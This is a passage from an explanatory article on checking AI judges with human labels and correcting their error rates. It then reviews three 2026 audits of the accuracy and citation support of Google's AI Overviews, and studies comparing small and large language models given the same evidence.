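2. For each writer, draw one random sample of sentences that the judge passed and another of sentences that it failed. A single random sample may contain too few of the rarer verdict. Spread both samples over many answers, because mistakes within one answer are often related.
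3. Have two people label each sentence separately. They should see the sentence and the cited text, but not the judge's verdict or the writer's name.
4. Record how often the two people agree, then settle their disagreements by discussion or with a third person.
5. Compare the settled labels with the judge's verdicts.

Raw agreement can make labels look more reliable than they are. If two people each mark 80% of sentences as supported, they will agree on 68% by chance alone (0.8² + 0.2²). *Cohen's kappa* (κ) allows for this:

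κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If these two people agree on 90% of sentences, κ is (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or about 0.69. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. If each had marked half the sentences as supported, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% agreement would give a κ of 0.80.

The κ between two people helps us interpret the κ between a judge and the settled labels. On factual support, Leung and colleagues' judges had κ values between 0.58 and 0.70. Those values could be close to the best possible if two careful people would reach only 0.70 with each other, but the study used one reviewer, so it couldn't measure agreement between people.

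Correlation can't replace this check, because a judge that scores every answer one point lower than people do correlates perfectly with them but never gives the same score. *Judge's Verdict* (2025), which compared 54 models with human annotators on 1,994 samples, concluded that correlation alone is not enough.

### Sensitivity and specificity

A judge's *sensitivity* is the share of supported sentences that it passes. Its *specificity* is the share of unsupported sentences that it fails. If the sample has a fixed number of sentences for each verdict, the tester has to scale the counts back up to match the full set before calculating either.

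Suppose the judge passes 1,200 of 2,000 sentences and fails 800, and people check 100 of each. They find that 98 of the passed sentences are supported, and so are 37 of the failed ones. Each checked pass stands for 12 sentences and each checked fail for 8, which gives these estimates for the full set:

| | Supported | Unsupported |
|---|---|---|
| Judge passed | 1,176 | 24 |
| Judge failed | 296 | 504 |

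Sensitivity is 1,176/1,472, or 0.80, and specificity is 504/528, or 0.95. Without scaling, sensitivity would be 98/135, or 0.73, because the sample overrepresents failed sentences.

The table also gives the true rate of support directly, as 1,472/2,000, or 74%. The judge's own figure was 60%.

### Correcting the score on new answers

If the judge's error rates stay the same, a team can use them to correct the judge's score on new answers without labelling a new sample every time it runs the test.

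Let *t* be the true share of supported sentences. The judge passes two groups of sentences. One is the supported sentences that it recognises, which make up sensitivity × *t* of the total. The other is the unsupported sentences that it wrongly accepts, which make up (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*). Adding the two gives the rate that the tester observes:

observed = sensitivity × *t* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *t*)

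Solving for *t* gives the correction:

true rate = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge passes 60% of sentences, with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95, the share of sentences that are actually supported is (0.60 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.55/0.75, or about 73%. Out of 1,000 sentences, about 733 would be supported. The judge would pass about 587 of those and wrongly pass about 13 of the other 267, for a total of 600, or 60%.

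Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models. The paper also shows that the direction of a judge's error depends on the true rate. With the error rates above, the judge's score is right only when the true rate is 20%. It understates support for writers with a higher true rate and overstates it for writers with a lower one. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the judge passes good and bad sentences at the same rate, and no formula can recover the true rate.

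The correction still works if the new answers are better or worse overall than the ones people labelled, as long as the judge passes the same share of supported sentences and fails the same share of unsupported ones as before. A new subject, a new writer or an update to the judge can change those shares, and then the team needs new labels.

### How many labels are enough

Error rates from a small sample are uncertain, and the correction magnifies that uncertainty. The table shows 95% margins of error, in percentage points, for the example above with 2,000 judged sentences. For "New labels", people checked equal numbers of passes and fails from the answers being scored. For "Old error rates", the team applied the formula using error rates from an earlier sample, in which half the sentences were supported and half unsupported.

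| Sentences labelled | People only, no judge | Judge plus new labels | Judge plus old error rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±8.7 | ±6.0 | ±11.4 |
| 400 | ±4.3 | ±3.2 | ±6.2 |
| 1,000 | ±2.7 | ±2.3 | ±4.5 |

Without correction, a tester would report 60% plus or minus 2 points, which excludes the true figure of 73%. Correcting the result with error rates from 100 old labels gives a range of roughly 62% to 85%, which includes 73% but is too wide to tell most pairs of writers apart. These margins are calculated as if every sentence were independent, so the real ones are somewhat larger.

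With the same number of labels, the formula gives a wider margin of error than having people grade a random sample. Lee and colleagues found this for all seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of chatbot answers. They calculate that a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the formula can do better. The best citation checkers average about 80%. Old error rates are still useful because reusing them requires no new labels, but a team making an important decision should label some of the answers it is deciding about.

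### When the judge is harder on one writer

Suppose two writers both have a true support rate of 75%. One stays close to the wording of its sources, and the judge recognises 90% of its supported sentences. The other paraphrases more, and the judge recognises 75% of its supported sentences. With a specificity of 0.95 for both, the judge reports support rates of 69% for the first writer and 58% for the second, an 11-point gap even though their true rates are the same.

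Correcting both scores with the average sensitivity widens the false gap to more than 14 points (82% and 68%), because the formula enlarges every difference between scores. Using each writer's own sensitivity brings both back to 75%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) likewise identifies the main risk of using one set of error rates for all models as differences in how accurately the judge scores each one.

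In figures from Upadhyay and colleagues, GPT-4.1 scored all 20 hand-graded systems at TREC 2025 higher than people did, by between 0.03 and 0.16. These uneven increases changed how some systems ranked. People gave the system genSubQ_merge 0.22 and wingii-3-rl-refined 0.18, but GPT-4.1 reversed their order by giving them 0.25 and 0.30.

Separate samples for each writer solve the problem but need more labels. The margin on the difference between two writers is about 8.5 points with 100 new labels per writer and about 4.6 points with 400. Detecting a gap of 3 points will take more than 400 labels per writer.

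### Can one AI grade another?

Language models can make the same kinds of mistakes, which is a common objection to using one to grade another. This is a serious problem when the judge relies on memory. A judge that has wrongly learned that glyphosate spares lawn grass will approve an answer that repeats the error. The problem is smaller when the judge has the cited passage or a list of nuggets, because it then has to compare two texts rather than recall the answer.

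A judge that makes mistakes can still help estimate an average over many answers if its error rates are measured. The judge in the example rejects one supported sentence in five, but with 400 new labels the team can estimate the true rate of supported sentences to within about 3 percentage points. To compare writers, the team needs separate human labels for each one, and the gap between the writers has to be larger than the margin of error.

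A judge's error rate doesn't help much with a single verdict, because it can't show whether that verdict is wrong. The rate is also unreliable if the people who label the sample can't agree. For example, if two doctors disagree about whether a piece of advice is safe, the tester has no firm standard for measuring the judge.

Rare, serious errors are hard to test for, even when people agree about them. If one answer in 500 contains dangerous advice, a random sample of 400 will probably contain one such answer or none, too few to measure how often the judge misses them. The tester can instead plant dangerous errors in a few hundred good answers and count how many the judge catches. If it misses some, people should read all the answers on the riskiest subjects, including those the judge passed.

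## What audits of Google's AI Overviews found

Three audits published in 2026 applied scores like these to AI Overviews. The share of statements that the cited text didn't support was 11% in one audit, 33% in another and 43% in the third. The teams used different queries and checked the citations in different ways, so the figures don't show whether overviews were getting better or worse.

### The three audits

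Oumi did its audit for The New York Times, which published the results in April 2026. It searched Google for the 4,326 SimpleQA questions in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and again in February 2026, after the upgrade to Gemini 3. Most links in an overview lead to a particular extract on the cited page, and Oumi's software saved both the overviews and these extracts. GPT-5 compared each overview with SimpleQA's answer key. HallOumi++, an unreleased Oumi tool, checked whether the extracts supported each claim.

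Xu and colleagues collected 7,583 overviews from their 55,393 trending queries. They used one model, Grok 4.1 Fast, both to split the overviews into factual claims and to judge whether the cited pages supported each claim. It gave verdicts on 98,020 claims, about 13 per overview. They did not check whether the claims were accurate.

Agnoli and colleagues put their 3,611 health questions to Google between 16 and 18 September 2026 and got 3,481 overviews. They used the public version of HallOumi, which has 8 billion parameters, to check whether sources supported the overviews' claims. They used GPT-4.1 to mark the answers against the rubrics doctors had written for HealthBench.

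### How often the answers were right

In Oumi's audit, 85% of overviews answered the question correctly in October and 91% in February. These scores cover only the direct answer. Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews* mentions an overview that gave the right age at which the baseball player Dick Drago died but the wrong date of death. That overview counts as correct if the question asks only for the age.

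Some of the wrong answers linked to the right page. The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* describes a question about the cellist Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame. Google linked to the organisation's site, which lists Ma as a member, but its overview included the false claim that there was no record of his induction. For a question about the river west of Goldsboro, North Carolina, Google found the right tourism site, but its overview gave the Neuse River as the answer instead of the Little River.

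The sources were worse for a question about when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Google cited a Facebook post, a travel blog and a Wikipedia page with conflicting information, and the overview said 1987 instead of 1986. Better sources might have prevented that error. The other two errors look more like mistakes by the model that wrote the overviews, although the text it received may have left out the line with the answer.

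News reports used the 9% error rate to estimate how many wrong answers Google gives. Chandler (2026), in *Google’s AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, estimated 616 million a day by assuming that half of Google's 5 trillion yearly searches show an overview. Xu and colleagues found overviews on only 13.7% of trending queries, and using that share lowers the estimate to about 169 million. Neither number is reliable, because the 9% comes from trivia questions that OpenAI chose for being difficult, and some of it reflects errors in the answer key. None of the three audits measured how often overviews answer ordinary searches correctly.

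The health overviews earned 38.2% of the available rubric points. They scored 54.2% on accuracy and 21.6% on completeness, which covers the steps, caveats and warning signs a doctor would expect.

The overviews scored 54% for accuracy, mostly because they left content out. Agnoli and colleagues attribute 89% of the lost points to missing content and 11% to stated errors, so errors account for only about 5 of the 46 lost points. Doctors wrote the rubrics to grade chatbot replies, which tend to be somewhat longer than overviews. Longer overviews scored slightly higher, so part of the low completeness score comes from the format.

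The results were more worrying when the rubric listed a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid. It did so for 2,065 of the overviews, and 22.2% of those made at least one such claim. One example is advice to check blood levels every two weeks for a drug that can become toxic within days. A general check for factually incorrect information missed many of these errors. 93.4% of overviews passed it, but 28% of those still made a claim that doctors had warned against. Overviews did better on emergencies, recommending care with appropriate urgency for 94.9% of 413 questions.

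The reliability of these scores depends on GPT-4.1's marking. On 3,000 sample answers, GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another. But that sample covered only the 34 general criteria that HealthBench uses across many conversations. About 85% of the criteria in the audit were specific to one question, and Agnoli and colleagues had no medical experts to check how GPT-4.1 marked those.

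### How often the cited text backed the answers

In Oumi's February round, the cited extracts supported 67% of claims, and 39% of overviews were both correct and fully supported. Another 52% were correct but contained at least one claim that the extracts didn't support. The unsupported claim may have been a side detail, since the checker tested every claim in the overview.

Xu and colleagues used five labels, which separate a contradiction from a fact that the cited pages don't mention:

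| Label | Share of claims | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 84.6% | A cited page states the claim | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
| Vague | 4.4% | The pages support it in broader terms | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Ambiguous | 1.4% | The cited pages disagree | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film, but one page says 2023 |
| Incorrect | 2.7% | A cited page contradicts it | Artemis II orbits the Moon, but the page describes a flyby |
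| Omitted | 7.0% | No cited page mentions it | Coachella tickets are available on AXS |

The last three labels add up to the 11.0% unsupported rate. Google has said that overviews "generally don't hallucinate in the ways that other LLM experiences might". The audit found 2,609 claims that contradicted a cited page, about one for every three overviews, although some were live figures that had changed before the crawler saved the page.

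The results look much worse when counted by overview rather than by claim. Only 41.9% of the overviews that Xu and colleagues could check had support for every claim. In Oumi's audit, the share was between 39% and 48%, depending on how many of the wrong answers were fully supported. The two audits roughly agree on the share of fully supported overviews, even though their results for individual claims differ by 22 points.

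The audits differ on how well the imperfect overviews are supported. If every overview had the same number of claims, about 81% of the claims in imperfect overviews would be supported in the trending-search audit, but less than half in the trivia audit. So if a report says "only 39% of overviews are trustworthy", the other 61% could each have one loose detail or be full of unsupported claims.

The health audit found the weakest support. Of its 24,060 statements, 20.8% were factual but had no citation, and 17.8% were headings or conversational remarks. For another 10.9%, the team couldn't read all the cited pages and found no support in the ones it could read. That left 12,175 statements to score. The automated checker, HallOumi, classified 47.1% of them as supported. Correcting for its known errors raised the estimate to 56.7%, with a 95% interval from 45.3% to 68.6%.

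The 56.7% leaves out factual statements with no citation, which a reader can't check by clicking. Including them lowers the supported share to about 40%. Overviews were also more likely to have no citations when the question was high-risk, meaning a mistake could do more harm (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions). Much of that difference came from long questions and ones with several turns. For short, single-turn questions, the rates were 7.5% and 4.3%.

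### Why the unsupported share runs from 11% to over 40%

The audits differ in almost every choice that affects the result:

| | Trivia questions | Trending searches | Health questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches made | October 2025 and February 2026 | March and April 2026 | September 2026 |
| Typical query | One obscure fact | A few words on current news or sport | A long question to a doctor |
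| What counts as one item | Each claim | Each factual claim, leaving out advice | A whole paragraph or bullet point |
| Text used for checking | The linked extracts | The full pages and the linked extracts | The full pages |
| Citations that can support an item | All in the overview | All in the overview | Only those attached to that item |
| Checker | HallOumi++ | Grok 4.1 Fast | HallOumi-8B |
| Unsupported share | 33% (February) | 11% | 43% (53% before correction) |

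The subject alone can't explain the gap. Health was the best-supported topic in the trending-search audit, with support for 94.8% of claims, although this is based on only about 74 overviews. Five months later, the health audit found support for only a little over half of the cited statements.

Differences in which citations count probably explain part of this. Suppose an overview on lawn weeds cites a university page after its first sentence and a shop's page after its second, but the fact in the second sentence appears only on the university page. Xu and colleagues would count that fact as supported, because they let any page cited in the overview support any claim. Agnoli and colleagues would count it as unsupported, because the link beside the sentence leads to the wrong page. The first method is better for detecting invented facts, and the second for checking whether the links are useful.

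Oumi's test is also stricter because it uses extracts, which may contain only the sentence or two that Google highlights and leave out text further down the page that confirms the claim.

The audits also counted different kinds of statement. Xu and colleagues told their model to leave out advice and instructions, which make up much of a health answer, so they would have excluded the unsupported instruction to keep a child awake after a bump on the head. Agnoli and colleagues kept instructions but graded whole paragraphs and bullet points. They accepted a paragraph or bullet point if at least half of its factual sentences had support. A paragraph of four factual sentences can therefore pass with two invented ones, so their method is not stricter in every respect.

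The checkers also processed the pages differently. Grok received the full text of all the cited pages at once. HallOumi-8B received each page in overlapping windows of 1,600 tokens, and a sentence passed only if a single window supported it. HallOumi-8B could therefore reject a sentence that combines facts from the top and bottom of a long page. The health team also ran a copy of the model compressed to four bits per parameter so that it would fit on one consumer graphics card.

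Correcting for the checker's errors lowers the health audit's unsupported share by about 10 percentage points. Restricting that audit to short, single-turn questions raises the uncorrected support rate only from 47.1% to 49.9%, so the conversational form of the questions doesn't explain much of the gap. The difference between short health questions and trending searches could still explain some of it.

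Missing pages inflated the share of unsupported claims for trending searches. Xu and colleagues didn't read posts on social media or video sites, although overviews often cite them. If those pages supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cite them, the unsupported share would fall from 11.0% to about 5.3%. Cited pages that changed quickly also inflated the figure. Only 48.2% of claims about climate had support, because most of those queries were about the weather, and the forecasts had changed by the time the crawler reached the pages.

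The remaining effects can't be separated using the published results, because the kind of query, the citation rule, the date and Google's model all differ between the trending-search audit and the health audit. Repeating the searches now wouldn't separate them either, because overviews vary so much. Xu and colleagues compared 17,867 pairs of searches for the same query on different days. When both searches returned an overview, the text was identical in 0.06% of pairs, and the average overlap between the cited pages was 0.16.

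A team could learn more by scoring one saved set of overviews in several ways. For example, checking each claim in the trending overviews against only its own citations would show how much of their high support rate depends on pooling.

### How far to trust the checkers

Each team had people check some of the automatic verdicts, but the samples were small.

Oumi's check was the smallest. Its staff tested HallOumi on 25 overviews, all with accurate answers, and reported no false positives and about 3% false negatives. Oumi doesn't say which mistake it counts as a false positive, or how many claims the 25 overviews contained. With a sample this small, a kind of error that appeared in none of the 25 could still affect up to about 14% of all overviews. Oumi also names GPT-5 as the judge of correctness but says its staff checked GPT-4's verdicts, and it gives no error rate for either model.

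In the health audit, two people labelled 100 statements, and HallOumi-8B agreed with them on 81. It rejected 16 of the 67 statements they considered supported and accepted 3 of the 33 they considered unsupported. If HallOumi++ made mistakes at the same rates, correcting for them would raise Oumi's 67% to about 86%. HallOumi++ is a newer model working on short extracts, so its error rates are probably lower. But 25 overviews are too few to show how much lower, and the difference could change Oumi's main result by many percentage points.

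Oumi had to assume what text Gemini received, so the 33% is better read as the share of claims that the cited extracts don't confirm than as the share that Gemini made up. The share may also differ in the overviews that Oumi left out, such as those that cite PDFs or whole pages.

Xu and colleagues checked 20 of Grok's verdicts for each of their five labels. The two people who did the checking agreed with each other almost perfectly. After they settled their differences, they agreed with Grok on 98 of the 100 verdicts, including all 60 labelled "ambiguous", "incorrect" or "omitted". Their agreement on those 60 is good evidence that the reported failures were mostly real, except where a page had changed or the crawler hadn't read it.

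The check gives much less information about failures that Grok missed. "Clear" verdicts make up 84.6% of the total, and the team checked 20 of them and found one mistake, which is compatible with a true error rate anywhere from almost zero to about 25%. If 5% of the clear claims were unsupported, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%. At 25%, it would be about 32%, close to Oumi's figure. The mistake may have been milder, such as a "clear" that should have been "vague". Checking several hundred clear verdicts would have been more useful than checking equal samples of all five labels, because a small error rate in the largest group affects so many claims.

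Splitting the overviews into claims also introduced some error. In 100 overviews, only 24 of the 1,379 claims the model extracted were faulty, but it missed 273 facts. The 11% figure does not account for missed facts.

The health audit tested its checker the most thoroughly and corrected for the errors it found. Its interval is 23 points wide, mainly because it had only 100 labels. Each person labelled different statements, so the team couldn't measure how often two people would agree.

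Its questions are harder to defend as typical of everyday searches. For about 40% of them, the team joined several messages from a user into one long query. Some of the rubrics also give points for asking the user for missing details, which suits a chatbot better than a summary above search results. The similar results for short questions make the support figure more convincing, but they don't show that the rubrics are a fair test of an overview.

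### Google's objections and Oumi's reply

Google disputed Oumi's audit. A spokesperson told Ortiz in a statement that the study "has serious holes" (*Why Google AI Overviews expose AI's biggest problem*, 2026). The company objected that one AI had graded another, that the benchmark was old and full of errors, and that its questions weren't what people search for.

In response to the objection about AI grading, Oumi said that every measurement has some uncertainty and that its hand check let it estimate the error. It also pointed out that using language models as judges is common, including at Google. A hand check is a sound way to estimate grading error, but Oumi's covered only 25 overviews. The objection is weaker against the accuracy figures, because GPT-5 graded the answers against an answer key.

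Errors in the answer key can explain some of the 9% of answers marked wrong in February. They are a weaker explanation for the rise from 85% to 91%, since Oumi used the same questions and key both times. They also have little to do with whether a cited extract supports a claim.

On the choice of questions, Oumi noted that Gemini models' scores on SimpleQA are within about 3 points of their scores on the corrected set that Google prefers. Those scores come from tests of the models, not AI Overviews, so they don't show how AI Overviews would have scored on the corrected set. They also don't answer the complaint that people rarely ask such questions. Maarten Sap, who studies language processing at Carnegie Mellon University, told Ortiz that this complaint was "somewhat valid".

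The trending-search audit partly supports Google's complaint. On queries people were typing into Google, it found an unsupported share a third as large as Oumi's, although its checking method was also more lenient. It didn't measure accuracy, so it can't show whether overviews are correct more or less than 91% of the time on real searches.

Google could answer that question itself, since it has the queries, the overviews and the text its model received. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, told Ortiz that the company had not published comprehensive, independently verified accuracy data. Sap defended testing through the public search page as the only option outsiders have, because Google doesn't offer researchers a more controlled way to query the feature.

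In coverage of the dispute, Chandler reports that Gemini 3 gives incorrect information for 28% of queries in Google's own tests, and that it does better when combined with search. The 28% probably comes from Gemini 3 Pro's closed-book score of 72.1% on SimpleQA Verified, so it isn't an error rate for AI Overviews.

### Accuracy and support came apart

Overviews became more accurate but less well supported between Oumi's two rounds. According to The Decoder, the linked sources did not fully support 37% of correct answers in October and 56% in February. Together with the accuracy scores, these figures imply that the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported fell from about 54% to about 40%.

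One possible cause is Gemini 3's better memory, since it may have recalled correct facts that aren't in its cited extracts. Oumi instead suggests that models that reason before answering may hallucinate more.

Longer answers could also explain the fall, because an overview with more claims is less likely to have all of them supported by its citations. Google may also have changed how it retrieves pages or chooses which extracts to link. The two rounds show that a product's accuracy can rise while its citations become less useful, so a team that changes its model needs to measure both.

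In the health audit, an overview's support rate was also almost unrelated to its score for accuracy and completeness. The correlation was 0.01, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Overviews without citations scored 40.4% on those criteria, and those with citations scored 39.2%. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training, that Google may add citations after the answer is written, or that the cited pages may not match current medical advice. Their data can't distinguish between these explanations.

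The near-zero correlation may also understate a real link. The team could score only about four statements per overview, and the checker disagreed with people on about one in five. A support rate based on four uncertain verdicts is a crude measure of a single overview, and such measures weaken correlations. On short questions, the correlation was still only 0.06. Most lost rubric points were for missing content, so the score also depends more on what an overview leaves out than on whether its statements are true.

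Citing credible sites didn't guarantee that an overview's claims were supported either. Xu and colleagues scored the cited sites' credibility using expert and public ratings of news sites, and the correlation between that score and support was 0.045. An overview can misstate a reputable page or add facts that aren't on it. The scores covered only about 60% of the cited links, and each applies to a whole site, so they can't show whether a particular page was reliable on the question.

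The audits' findings differ on whether overviews cite better sources than the ordinary results. Xu and colleagues found an average credibility score of 0.732 for cited sites and 0.645 for the first page of results, but the advantage disappeared under another measure based on links between news sites. In the health audit, cited pages did slightly worse than the top five results on four of six criteria, such as naming a qualified author or disclosing funding. Choosing better pages also wouldn't ensure that the model represents them accurately.

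### The size of the model

No audit compared models of different sizes, so none of the figures measures the effect of size. The closest comparison is between Oumi's two rounds, because Google upgraded its model between them, but the upgrade was a change of generation, and outsiders don't know the size of either model. The Decoder thought Search was probably running a less capable Flash version of Gemini 3 when Oumi tested it. Even if that is right, the 91% shows only what one product achieved with that model, not what a more capable one would have scored with the same pages.

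The same problem applies to individual mistakes. The overview that denied Yo-Yo Ma's membership looks like a misreading that a stronger model would avoid, but only a test on frozen evidence could confirm that.

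## Small and large models given the same evidence

The cleanest way to test the effect of model size is to give every model the same evidence, but few researchers have done this. In the most pessimistic result so far, Pandey found that small models usually answered incorrectly even when given passages containing the answer.

### When the passage contains the answer

Pandey used 756 questions, each with a Wikipedia passage that contained the accepted answer. The table shows how often four models got the exact answer to questions they couldn't answer from memory:

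| Model size | Ordinary search results | Passage containing the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 360 million parameters | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1.5 billion | 4.6% | 10.0% |
| 3 billion | 6.2% | 12.8% |
| 7 billion | 8.0% | 14.6% |

The passages also seemed to do harm. Of the questions that the 7-billion-parameter model had answered correctly from memory, it got only 58.4% right when given a passage containing the answer. Its overall accuracy rose only from 18.5% to 22.7%. Pandey concludes that models of this size are limited mainly by how well they use text, so better search alone won't help them much.

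The scoring accounts for some of the failures. Pandey used exact match, which penalises extra words. Asked when the Eiffel Tower was built, the 3-billion-parameter model answered that it was constructed between 1887 and 1889. The expected answer was "1889", so the response scored zero. Accepting answers like this would raise the largest model's score from 14.6% to about 21%.

Exact match also exaggerates the harm. Pandey chose the "known" questions because the model's answers to them matched the answer key without a passage, so its score on them could only fall. If the model answered "Denmark" from memory and "According to the context, Denmark" with the passage, the test would count the second answer as lost knowledge.

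Bad passages probably don't explain most of the failures. Some passages may have contained the right words without answering the question, but leaving out the 15% with the lowest scores changed the results by no more than a point. Some mistakes also clearly came from the model itself. Asked who directed *Schindler's List*, the 3-billion-parameter model named Liam Neeson, who acted in it.

The four models date from 2024, and Pandey compressed them to four bits per parameter. As a check, Pandey ran an uncompressed Llama 3.1 8B on 200 questions, and its accuracy fell from 24.0% without search results to 17.5% with the best of three search methods. But this model never received the passages chosen to contain the answer. The search covered only about 2% of English Wikipedia, and its top five results contained the answer for about one question in six. The check therefore mostly shows that irrelevant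 text can distract a model, which is a different problem from failing to use a page that contains the answer.

Pandey didn't test a frontier model either. If one had scored 40% on the same passages, marked the same way, most of the small models' failures would have come from the test itself. Without that comparison, the 14.6% doesn't show how far behind small models are.

### Compact models on an ordinary computer

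In *Little Brains, Big Feats*, Baturova, Bruches and colleagues (2026) got much better results from one of the same models. They gave 500 questions in Russian, with the same reference documents, to 17 models of up to 8 billion parameters and to OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Three language models scored the answers from 0 to 1, so a correct answer could be worded in any way. Faithfulness measures whether the documents support the answer.

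| Model | Correctness | Faithfulness | Seconds per answer without a graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.32 | 0.42 | 115 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.64 | 0.77 | 67 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.58 | 0.74 | 55 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.71 | 0.80 | 71 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.83 | 339 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.73 | 0.89 | – |
| GPT-5-mini without documents | 0.47 | – | – |

Qwen2.5 7B scored 14.6% in Pandey's test but 0.64 in Baturova and colleagues' test, where it was also compressed to about four bits, so compression can't be the main reason for the low score. Differences in marking may not explain the whole gap, because the two tests used different questions and passages, and Pandey's figure leaves out questions the model could already answer without the passages. But a model that can't use retrieved text would not score 0.64 on questions where GPT-5-mini scored 0.47 without the documents and 0.73 with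 them.

The model's generation mattered at least as much as its size. Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters scored far higher than the older Llama 2 with 7 billion. Within the Qwen3 family, going from 1.7 to 4 billion parameters added 0.13 to correctness, and doubling that to 8 billion added only 0.01. A result from 2024 is therefore a poor guide to what a small model can do now.

The 4-billion-parameter model scored about the same as GPT-5-mini on correctness. With 500 questions, the margin of error on each score is up to 4 points, so a 2-point gap could be chance. The small model more often included claims the documents didn't support, and the resulting 9-point gap in faithfulness is too large to be chance.

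GPT-5-mini was also one of the three judges, which may have raised its own scores. Baturova and colleagues tested the judges by asking them to distinguish correct answers from answers to unrelated questions. That is much easier than spotting one unsupported detail in a good answer, so the judges' near-perfect results are weak evidence that the faithfulness scores are precise.

GPT-5-mini is a low-cost model in its family, so the study doesn't show whether a frontier model would have done better. It does support replacing an inexpensive closed model with a 4-billion-parameter one for short factual questions. More than half of the questions had a single fact as the answer, and some of the rest needed only a yes or no.

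At the speeds in the table, this hardware is also too slow for a live search feature, since users are unlikely to wait 71 seconds for an answer. On a data-centre chip the same model would answer in a second or two. Qwen3 8B was nearly five times slower than the 4-billion-parameter model, probably because it wrote out its reasoning before answering.

### Scholarly questions

The gap in faithfulness suggests that citing is harder for small models than answering. Kelber, Jobst and colleagues (2026) measured citations directly in *Do We Need Bigger Models for Science?* They built a search system over 165,000 scientific papers and used it with Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B. Neither model takes part in the search, so both should have received the same passages.

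On 108 questions that required combining several papers, a judge scored the answers from 1 to 5 for organisation, relevance and coverage. The smaller model averaged 3.72 and the larger one 4.04. Citation F1, which combines citation precision and recall, was low for both models, at 17.7% for the smaller and 24.9% for the larger.

Training closed more than four fifths of the gap in both quality and citations. After Kelber and colleagues trained the 3-billion-parameter model on examples of scholarly answers, its best all-round version scored 3.98 for quality and 23.9% for citations. A company with enough good examples may therefore gain more from training its small model than from moving up to the next size, at least within this range.

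Both models scored higher on quality without retrieved papers (4.19 and 4.32), although they had no sources to cite. Kelber and colleagues suggest that long inputs make writing harder for small models. The judge's three measures also don't cover accuracy, so a fluent but wrong answer from memory can still score well.

They also tested the models on biomedical questions with the answers yes, no or maybe. The results show when size helped:

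| Evidence | 3 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The relevant abstract | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| None | 64.4% | 64.8% |
| Search results from papers mostly in other fields | 49.1% | 45.9% |

The two models were level when given no evidence. When both had the right abstract, the larger model led by 13 points, so it was better at interpreting a study. Good evidence can widen the gap between models if the question takes some reasoning. With poor search results, the larger model lost its lead and both models did badly. A model's score on ordinary search results is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester knows how often those results were relevant.

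### Changing the writer in a research agent

Zendel and colleagues at RMIT University provide the most detailed comparison with a strong model. They entered seven systems in TREC 2026. In each system, a model searches about 563 million documents, keeps the useful passages, and writes a cited report of up to 1,024 words. A report can be more than three times as long as the average health overview, so it takes much more planning and selection.

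Before submitting its systems, the team tested changes to one of them, a single part at a time. GPT-5.6-Terra gave each of the resulting reports on 15 requests an overall score from 0 to 3. Terra and Luna are cheaper models in the same OpenAI family as Sol.

| Writer | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 2.267 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra or GPT-5.6-Luna | 1.867 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B | 1.400 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.200 |

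The team also made 12 changes to the rest of the system, including how it searched and how much of each result the model could preview. Ten of them changed the average score by at most 0.067, which is one point on one of the 15 reports. The other two lowered it by 0.133. Switching from Sol to either cheaper model in the same family lowered the average by 0.40, or six points in total across the 15 reports. Switching to GPT-OSS-120B lowered the total by 16 points.

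These differences are large even for such a small set of requests, though a judge from Sol's own family may have added to them. The model that writes the answer in this system also chooses the searches, so each model wrote from different evidence, and a low score could come from bad queries as well as bad writing. The 12 changes adjusted a system that already searched well, so they don't test Brave's claim about what better evidence can do for a weaker model.

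### One agent's evidence, another model's report

To test writing separately from searching, the team took evidence that one of its GPT-5.6 systems had collected and gave it to Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B. This is the study's only comparison that held the evidence fixed. Qwen3-Next is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3 billion of its 80 billion parameters for each token.

With that evidence, Qwen's reports averaged 1.267, up from 1.20 when Qwen models did all the work. A development version of the same system with GPT-5.6-Luna as the main model scored 2.267. Better evidence therefore closed only about 0.07 points of a gap of more than one point, so most of Qwen's problem appears to have been in the writing.

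The detailed scores suggest that Qwen didn't recognise the relevance of some of the evidence it was given. Its score for synthesis, meaning how well a report brings its material together, rose by 0.154 out of 2. But its score for implicit criteria, which cover things a good report should include even though the request doesn't mention them, rose by just 0.006.

Zendel and colleagues describe their internal tests as limited, and a single replay on a small set of requests can't give a precise figure for the gap. The replay probably also overstates the gap for ordinary search answers, because something like a 100-word answer about lawn weeds has few implicit requirements and little structure to plan. It is much better evidence about requests with many parts than about questions with one clear answer.

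### Coverage and cost in the official results

The official evaluation used two batches of requests. For the first, human assessors listed the points that a good report should cover. For the second, assessors wrote one list and a program produced another. GPT-6.1 Sol then checked which points each report fully covered. The figures below are the share of vital points covered, with the team's estimate of the cost of generating a report.

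| System | Main model | Cost per report | First batch | Second batch, human nuggets | Second batch, machine nuggets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sol-research-first | GPT-5.6-Sol | $2.82 | 0.892 | 0.684 | 0.649 |
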